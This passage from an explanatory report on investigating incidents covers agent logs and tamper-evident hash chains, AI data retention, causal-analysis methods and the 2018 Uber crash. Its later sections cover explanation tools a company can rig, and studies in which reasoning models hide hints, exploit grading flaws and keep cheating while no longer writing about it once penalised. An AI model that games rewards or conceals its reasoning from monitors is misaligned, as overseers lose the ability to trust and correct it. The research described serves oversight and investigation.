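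This list is expert opinion. Two editorial authors wrote the paper with input from 23 experts in universities and industry, who are also co-authors. Each expert contributed within their own area of expertise, and according to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply endorsement of every subsection. The paper describes no questionnaire, interview procedure or vote, so a reader can't tell how many of the 23 would insist on a particular field. The paper also doesn't test the list on a real incident.

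It leaves several practical problems open, including which fields should be mandatory, how to document autonomy, how to store so much data efficiently, and how much time before and after an incident the log needs to cover. Another is the "semantic gap" between what a log records and what an investigator needs to know. For example, a browser log may show a click on a region of a page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". Detailed reports could also attract attackers, who might cause an incident to make a company disclose confidential information.

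Researchers disagree about whether to store the chain of thought. Pustozerova and colleagues would keep all of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources consulted, the code versions and the chain of delegation. It leaves out reasoning text because the text varies between models and may contain private or proprietary material, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. These fields would show what an agent did, but they would not help decide whether Copilot's model had recognised the hidden commands as malicious. Deployers who are allowed to keep reasoning text probably should, with tighter limits on who can read it.

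### Detecting changes to a log

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed the records. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any piece of text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

The symbol || means joining two pieces of text end to end. Here is a log with three records, using invented four-character fingerprints. (Real ones are much longer.)

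| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Record | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 10:02, agent reads email 417 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e | 10:03, agent opens salaries.xlsx | b94a |
| 3 | b94a | 10:04, agent sends the file to an outside address | 2f60 |

Suppose someone later edits record 2 so that the agent appears to have opened menu.docx. An investigator who recalculates its fingerprint gets, say, 51d8 instead of b94a. The forger could write 51d8 into the log, but then the fingerprint of record 3 would no longer match.

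A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from the edited record onward. Someone could also delete record 3 and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. An outsider who holds a copy of 2f60 can detect both changes. For this reason, the system for controlling what agents may do in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets operators save the latest fingerprint in external storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that without such an external copy, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

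Bindschaedler and colleagues publish fingerprints on a public blockchain. In tests on simulated workloads, their recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think a blockchain is worth using mainly when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. Otherwise, a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

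### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's scaffold falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

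Logs can also lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the scaffold rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

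The log, or at least a second log, therefore has to come from outside the agent's reach. Dai and colleagues recorded theirs at two points that a scaffold cannot avoid, its traffic with the model and its actions on the computer. They then compared this log with the scaffold's own in both directions, looking for missing entries and invented ones. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a harder test, with the rules fixed beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. Panels of three human readers who had only the scaffold's record did much worse, spotting 37 percent of a separate set of 115 altered records by majority vote.

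An outside log of the model's traffic would not have been enough by itself. In another experiment, the researchers made the scaffold change a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The log therefore contained the false result, and only the separate record of what had happened on the computer showed that the test had failed. All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less, so the method may work less well for agents that run for days. It is also far from standard practice, as none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

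In an ordinary business, the second log may already exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve any email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The mail server's log shows that the email went out, but the approval server has no record of an approval. If the approval server's log is complete, the agent broke the policy, even if the user meant the click as approval.

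Zhao also imagines that the agent's log passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators can't choose between these explanations until they find another record that identifies the sender. Zhao wants standards bodies to ask deployers to name an independent source of records for every kind of consequential action. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026.

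### Privacy and how long to keep the data

An agent's complete log may include its user's emails, medical questions and passwords. Since 2025, AI companies have changed their rules on storing such data, largely to detect misuse.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for many business customers with zero-retention agreements. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags one. A log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

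*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the models with sensitive data. In September Anthropic announced a system that would store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The headline slightly overstates the change, because customers who do not qualify must still accept 30-day retention, including for the newer Fable 5.2.

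OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a way to look for risks across several interactions while eligible business customers keep zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) adds that OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. The content would stay on the customer's systems, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Amazon, which sells access to several companies' models, offers a mode that stores nothing, but AWS's *Data retention* warns that this mode blocks requests to any model that requires retention.

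These arrangements protect confidential data, but they can make incidents harder to investigate. If a company's agent harms an outsider, that company may hold the only copy of the transcript. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies in Anthropic's new system. Zero retention also removes an independent check on the operator's logs. Dai and colleagues obtained a model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the second log byte for byte. An investigator who suspects an operator of rewriting its logs can make the same comparison only if the provider kept copies.

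Redaction can ease the conflict. If each entry in a hash chain contains only a fingerprint of the sensitive text, the operator can store the text separately and delete it later without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* uses this design. Investigators can still confirm afterward that the agent made the request and check whether the system allowed it, but they can't read the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company could disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. However, a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it.

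Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for longer when the work is riskier, even if nobody has reported harm. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions and agents that can buy things through a user's accounts or view material about weapons. They also suggest strict limits on who qualifies for zero retention. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the EU's six-month minimum retention period could expire before anyone notices that an attacker has been gradually corrupting an agent.

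Keeping everything for years would be hard to justify, but a deployer could keep a basic record of tool calls, approvals and memory changes for much longer than the full text. Anthropic already separates the two for some business customers. According to its *API and data retention*, it keeps a feed of account activity for six years and lets each organisation set its own retention policy for chats and files.

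## How do investigators get from records to causes?

Even a complete log only lists events. Investigators still have to work out which events affected the outcome and why the people and software involved acted as they did. They have several methods for this, and most inquiries use more than one.

### Timelines, counterfactuals and the five whys

An inquiry usually starts with a timeline that puts every source of evidence on one clock. For the invented triage death, it would combine records from the blood pressure monitor, the ranking software and the nurse's screen with the staff's recollections. Two devices' clocks can disagree by enough to make a late blood pressure reading appear to have arrived before the software ranked the patient. A good timeline exposes gaps and contradictions and rules out anything that happened too late to matter, but it doesn't show which of the remaining events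 mattered.

Investigators use a counterfactual test to identify causes. They imagine one condition had been different while everything else stayed the same, and ask whether the harm would have been less likely or less severe. If so, that condition was a contributing factor. Rerunning the triage model with the dead man's true blood pressure is one such test.

The investigator has to specify what replaces the condition. Without the filled-in value, the software might have shown a warning, waited for the reading or refused to rank the man at all, and he might have survived in only one of those versions. The test can also miss a cause when another would have produced the same result. If a second fault would have given the man a 4 even with the right blood pressure, correcting either fault alone would leave his rank unchanged, so investigators would have to correct both at once to see the effect.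 Far too many other conditions pass the test. For example, the man would not have died in the waiting room if the hospital had never opened an emergency department, so investigators keep only the conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed.

The "five whys", a technique that Toyota made famous, is quicker. The team asks why the man waited, then asks why about each answer. He waited because the software ranked him 4. It ranked him 4 because it had filled in a normal blood pressure, and it did that because the reading was late. The reading was late because the monitor was on a slow network, and the network was slow because the hospital had postponed an upgrade. A ward team can do this in ten minutes, and it gets people past the first person they thought of blaming. Its weakness is that it takes only one answer to each question. Another team could answer the first question by saying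 that the nurse saw no warning, and trace that to the department's decision to switch the warning off. Both chains are true, and the technique gives no way to choose between them. Stopping after five questions is also arbitrary.

Any search for a single "root cause" has the same defect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, calls it "root cause seduction" and warns that it gives an illusion of control. An organisation fixes one symptom and then has a similar accident. If the hospital only upgrades its network, the software will still report a made-up normal blood pressure the next time a cable fails. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues associate the search for a root cause with the accident models that dominated until the 1960s, which also tended to blame individuals.

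### Layers, categories and control

The layered-defences model, better known as the Swiss cheese model, replaces the chain with a stack of protections whose weaknesses, or holes, can line up. Winfield and colleagues describe it as one of the most widely applied accident models. It is easy to explain to a board of directors, and it leads investigators to ask why each hole was there.

One budget cut can open holes in several layers at once, but the picture can mislead people into thinking that the layers are independent. The engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of the Bhopal chemical plant in India, which had many separate safety measures before its gas disaster. Poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and the plant had turned its refrigeration off.

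The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses, turns the layers into categories. Its four levels are unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the triage case, these might be, respectively, the nurse's acceptance of the rank, the screen with no warning, the manager who let staff disable the warning, and the postponed upgrade. HFACS is most useful for comparing many incidents, since 200 reports coded the same way may reveal a pattern that no single report does. The system, contextual and cognitive factors that Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents serve a similar purpose. But categorising a factor doesn't explain why it occurred, and having a category for unsafe acts encourages analysts to find one.

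Leveson's own method treats safety as a problem of control. Traditional methods look for something that broke, but software often causes harm when it "does exactly what the developers intended". A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its model of the situation and uses feedback to keep that model up to date. The triage software had a model of a patient with normal blood pressure, and nothing corrected it, so the man could die without any part of the hospital malfunctioning.

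Her method for analysing accidents is called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It has five parts:

1. Assemble the basic information: the events, the hazard, the safety limits that the system should have respected, and the questions still open.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, what each could do and what feedback each received.
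3. Examine each controller in turn, including what it did, what its model of the situation was and why the action made sense at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or a gradual loss of safety margins.
5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and check later whether they worked.

Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods by applying each to the Uber crash described below. Only CAST and AcciMap, a diagram linking decisions from the equipment up to government policy, covered every level of the system. They recommended AcciMap overall for road crashes. But some of their criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and they rated the methods' practicality themselves. CAST takes a lot of work, so a hospital would probably reserve it for deaths and the most alarming near misses.

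### Hindsight and blame

Investigators know the outcome, which the people involved did not know when they acted, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. After the triage death, a rank of 4 for a man who was bleeding internally looks absurd. At 2:10 that morning he was another patient with stomach pain, and nothing on the nurse's screen was alarming. Phrases such as "should have noticed" are a warning sign in a draft report, because they describe what someone didn't do and leave out why what they did seemed reasonable. Investigators can check for this bias by looking at similar decisions that turned out well. If the department's nurses accepted a 4 for 300 such patients that year, this nurse was not unusually careless.

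In a blameless review, investigators ask how and why things happened, and the organisation agrees not to punish people for what they disclose. Investigators learn more this way because staff who are safe from discipline will mention, for example, that everyone ignores the alarm on bed six, or that they switched off a warning to get through the night.

A blameless review can also let people off too easily. If every finding is about "the system", a manager who ignored three written warnings may escape blame along with the nurse, and the dead man's family may reasonably suspect a cover-up. Many organisations therefore exclude reckless or deliberate violations from their promise not to blame staff. Someone then has to decide what counts as reckless, often in hindsight, and staff who distrust that person will keep quiet. Blameless reviews help organisations learn but are poor at holding people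 to account, so organisations need a separate process for that.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed her. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

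The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from Uber's logs, the car's cameras, phone records and interviews. Uber supplied its data and played it back for the investigators, who found that the car's movements matched those recorded by Volvo's factory-fitted recorders. The table shows how the software's representation of Herzberg, the pedestrian, changed. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

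| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
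| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Declares an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

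The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph in the last few seconds before the software recognised the emergency. The log of the software's plans shows that the car was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator with only a record of its speed could easily have concluded that it was reacting to Herzberg.

### Where the time went

The latest moment at which braking could have prevented the collision follows from the stopping distance. Just before the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.4 metres per second (43 mph). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If the brakes reach that level at once, the distance d needed to stop from speed v with braking a is:

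d = v² / 2a = 19.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

At 19.4 metres per second, the car covers 27 metres in about 1.4 seconds. Braking therefore had to begin about 1.4 seconds before impact, but the software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before it.

Uber's limits were tighter than this suggests, because the software also kept braking from building up faster than 5 m/s³. The calculation gives quite different deadlines under other assumptions.

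| Assumption | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building up at Uber's original limit | 40 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², building up at the faster limit Uber adopted later | 30 m | 1.6 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 1.4 s |
| 9 m/s² at once, roughly what Tempe police found the car could achieve | 21 m | 1.1 s |

By the time the car recognised the danger, it could not have stopped within Uber's braking limits, although its brakes might just have stopped it in ideal conditions. The one-second suppression still mattered because braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed and given Herzberg more time to get across.

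When the system first detected her, she was about 107 metres away, and gentle braking, at less than 2 m/s², would have stopped the car in time. Several design decisions delayed braking until too little time remained.

The most serious problem was how the software handled movement. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. A new object has no measured motion, so each switch between "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle" made a woman who was walking steadily across the road look stationary again.

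Her classification also determined the path the software predicted for her. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. It therefore still got her path wrong at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when it had briefly kept the same label and had some tracking history. It was not designed to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. A correct "pedestrian" label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to calculate her path from her movement.

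At 1.5 seconds, the software detected room to pass on her right and planned to steer around her. The software treated her as stationary when it made that plan, but 0.3 seconds later she was in the planned path.

The software then suppressed its response for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It could not brake hard just to reduce the harm, so it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for almost anyone to react.

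Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, giving her time to walk clear in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

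The quality of a counterfactual test like Volvo's depends on the simulation. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and its system was designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car in the crash was going. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

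### The operator, the company and the state

Investigators who rely on candid interviews still need records to check them. The operator was watching television on her phone, and records from the streaming service show a programme playing throughout the trip. The camera inside the car shows her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In her interview, she said that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events. But the tablet recorded no interaction at that point.

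The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash. The Tempe police reached a similar conclusion, which the human-factors specialist Marc Green disputes in *Death By Uber Part 2*. He argues that the police visibility test was misguided, that the police misunderstood the research on reaction times, and that data on ordinary drivers doesn't apply to people supervising a self-driving car. In the visibility test, an officer drove at 5 mph towards a colleague with a bicycle, which is very different from encountering a stranger at 44 mph. Green's last objection is the most interesting because it concerns which counterfactual to use. Investigators could compare the operator with an alert driver, or with a typical person who, like her, had watched a car drive itself around the same loop 73 times.

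The NTSB's report supports the second comparison. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators consistently finds that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the automation gets better, an effect called automation complacency. Uber also had evidence of this from its own operators, and disciplining them had not fixed the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It checked infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher.

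About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to log unusual events, and using one operator allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The change gave the remaining operator an extra task that required looking away from the road, and it removed a colleague who would have noticed the television programme.

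Uber's test unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety. This best explains how the separate decisions combined. Suppressing the brakes is defensible if an alert operator is ready to take over, as is having one operator if the car can brake for itself. Nobody was responsible for noticing that Uber had done both and had also switched off Volvo's system.

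That judgement does not rest only on hindsight, because Uber had the relevant information before the crash and had not put it into the software. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, afterwards called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for such crossings.

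Arizona placed almost no requirements on developers, who did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if they had a person in the car. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one by the time of the report, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver.

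The road may also have contributed. Its central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, but also signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### Findings and consequences

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight.

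This wording shows the trouble with singling out one cause. The report's 19 findings describe a company that removed one protection after another, but its headline cause is the operator, the last person who could have prevented the crash. The statement doesn't directly mention the lost movement history or the suppressed braking. Readers who saw only the headline cause could have concluded that Uber needed a better operator.

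The six recommendations take a broader view, and none of them concerns the operator personally or asks for a particular change to the software. The board asked:

- NHTSA to make the safety self-assessments compulsory, and to evaluate whether each developer has adequate safeguards;
- Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit;
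- the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same;
- Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

Uber had already made its technical changes. It stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only soften a collision. Volvo's safety systems stayed on because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator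 in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

According to Uber's own simulation, the new software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not caused more false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, and the original worry was about a car driving at 45 mph.

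Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, before the unit had completed its safety management system, which it expected to take until 2024. The safety inquiry spread responsibility across the company and two levels of government, but prosecutors charged only the operator. They had decided before the sale not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

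### What separate stages made visible

Investigators could explain so much of this crash because Uber's software worked in stages and logged the output of each. One stage detected and classified objects, another predicted their paths, another planned the car's route, and a set of rules handled emergencies. Investigators saw that the sensors had picked Herzberg up early, which ruled out darkness or a broken radar as the main explanation. They also saw that the prediction was wrong and that the emergency rules then worked as written. The system reported no faults during the trip, which makes the crash a good example of Leveson's point about software that does what its developers intended.

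A single end-to-end neural network would be harder to investigate. It takes in sensor data and directly produces a steering path or driving commands, and developers train it as one piece. Its log might contain the camera images and the resulting path, with nothing in between that corresponds to "bicycle" or "stationary". Investigators would have the same evidence about the operator, the company and Arizona. But they would struggle to tell whether the network had failed to detect Herzberg, had expected her to stay in the left lane, or had predicted the collision and still not braked, and each of these failures would need a different repair.

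Investigators could replay the last six seconds with changes, such as removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk, and see whether the car brakes earlier. This would show which features of the scene mattered, though not necessarily how the network used them. Developers can also train a network to output the objects it detects and the paths it predicts they will take. Those outputs are useful only if the network's driving depends on the same information, which investigators would have to test.

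Records from separate stages did not explain everything in Tempe either. The log shows that the software kept changing Herzberg's classification, but not why. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the lack of a "pedestrian" label to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not account for them crossing the road there. That explains the wrong prediction but not the wrong label. The bicycle at her side may have confused the classifier, but the published log does not show whether it did.

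## Can a system's own account of its reasons be believed?

When the records don't show why a system acted as it did, as with the changing labels in Tempe, investigators can apply an explanation tool, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. If the system is a language model, they can also read the reasoning it wrote before it acted, or question it afterwards. These methods quickly give a plausible account, but a reader usually can't tell from the account whether it is true.

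### Dividing an output among its inputs

Most explanation tools give each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Many use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

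Suppose the invented hospital's triage model calculates an urgency score between 0 and 1, and a woman arrives with low blood pressure (feature A) and a fast pulse (feature B). The model cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst replaces it with a baseline value, here a healthy adult's.

| Blood pressure | Pulse | Urgency score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 0.2 |
| Hers (A) | Healthy | 0.5 |
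| Healthy | Hers (B) | 0.3 |
| Hers (A) | Hers (B) | 0.9 |

The effect of each feature depends on which one the analyst adds first. Adding A first raises the score by 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5), and adding it after B raises the score by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9). The Shapley value of A is the average of these increases, 0.45. For B, the increases are 0.1 and 0.4, and the average is 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, the whole difference between her score and the healthy adult's.

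For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so the tools usually test only a sample of them.

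An investigator would normally ask how much the woman's score would have dropped if her blood pressure had been healthy and her pulse still fast. The answer is 0.6. The Shapley value is 0.45 because it averages that drop with the effect of blood pressure on a patient with a healthy pulse, which she did not have.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose the analyst compares her with a patient who has the same low blood pressure but a healthy pulse. The baseline score is now 0.5, and only the pulse differs, so blood pressure (A) gets 0 and pulse (B) gets 0.4. Her blood pressure was the main reason for her score and now gets no credit, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she is more urgent than a healthy adult, and the second explains why she is more urgent than another patient with low blood pressure.

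This could mislead an inquiry into the hypothetical triage death. The filled-in blood pressure was already close to the healthy baseline, so swapping one for the other would barely change the output, and the tool would give blood pressure a share of about zero. An investigator who concluded from this that blood pressure was irrelevant would miss the false reading.

### How the tools disagree and how companies can game them

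Another popular tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often ranked different features as most important, and sometimes differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem at work and had no principled way to resolve it.

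A company can also design a model to make these tools give false explanations. LIME and common versions of SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that used race to classify real people's records but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. The tools then often reported the harmless feature as the main reason for decisions that depended on race. Some carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests in a similar way, using software that cut emissions only when it detected a test.

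A company can get a convenient explanation without rigging its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers disputes in which the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. The party giving it can try different tools, settings and baselines and present the result it likes best. The other party can't easily show that this choice was wrong, because there is no agreed correct explanation to compare it with. A developer and an injured person usually have opposing interests of this kind after an incident.

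Later work found mathematical limits to feature attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that methods whose shares add up to the whole output difference, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output of a fairly complex model, such as a neural network. In *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed small classifiers for which the Shapley calculation gives weight to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. These are worst cases, and the tools may do much better on an ordinary model, but an investigator can't assume that the model in an incident is an easy case.

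Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. In the triage case, that means rerunning the model with the true blood pressure. An attribution tool is still useful for choosing what to test first when a model has hundreds of inputs.

### Does the reasoning text mention what changed the answer?

A language model can describe its reasons in ordinary sentences, which no attribution tool can do. Researchers test these descriptions by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. If the cue changed the answer but the chain of thought leaves it out, the chain of thought is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what drove the answer.

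Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions on 13 tasks. In one condition, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models almost never mentioned them. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a cue, the model correctly explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With a cue towards the wrong answer, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and probably came from another sport.

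Newer models generate long reasoning before they answer, which might have revealed more of the reasons for their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each question with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, including a remark from a user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and R1's in 39 percent.

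Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments where a flaw let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

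Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, although leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one. Much of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write.

The hints were also very easy to use. A model could copy the suggested answer without working anything out, so it didn't have to write about the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with harder hints, which a model could use only by working through several steps. The models then almost always wrote those steps down. An agent that plans a long series of actions is more like this second case, because it usually has to write its plan down to keep track of it.

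Reasoning text, though incomplete, is useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model look for cheating in another model's coding work. The monitor caught 95 percent of the systematic cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Partly for this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call such monitoring promising but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

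These results suggest that investigators should weigh reasoning text according to what it contains. A written plan to break a rule is strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce one otherwise. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, and the absence of a stated motive is weaker still.

### Newer models write down less

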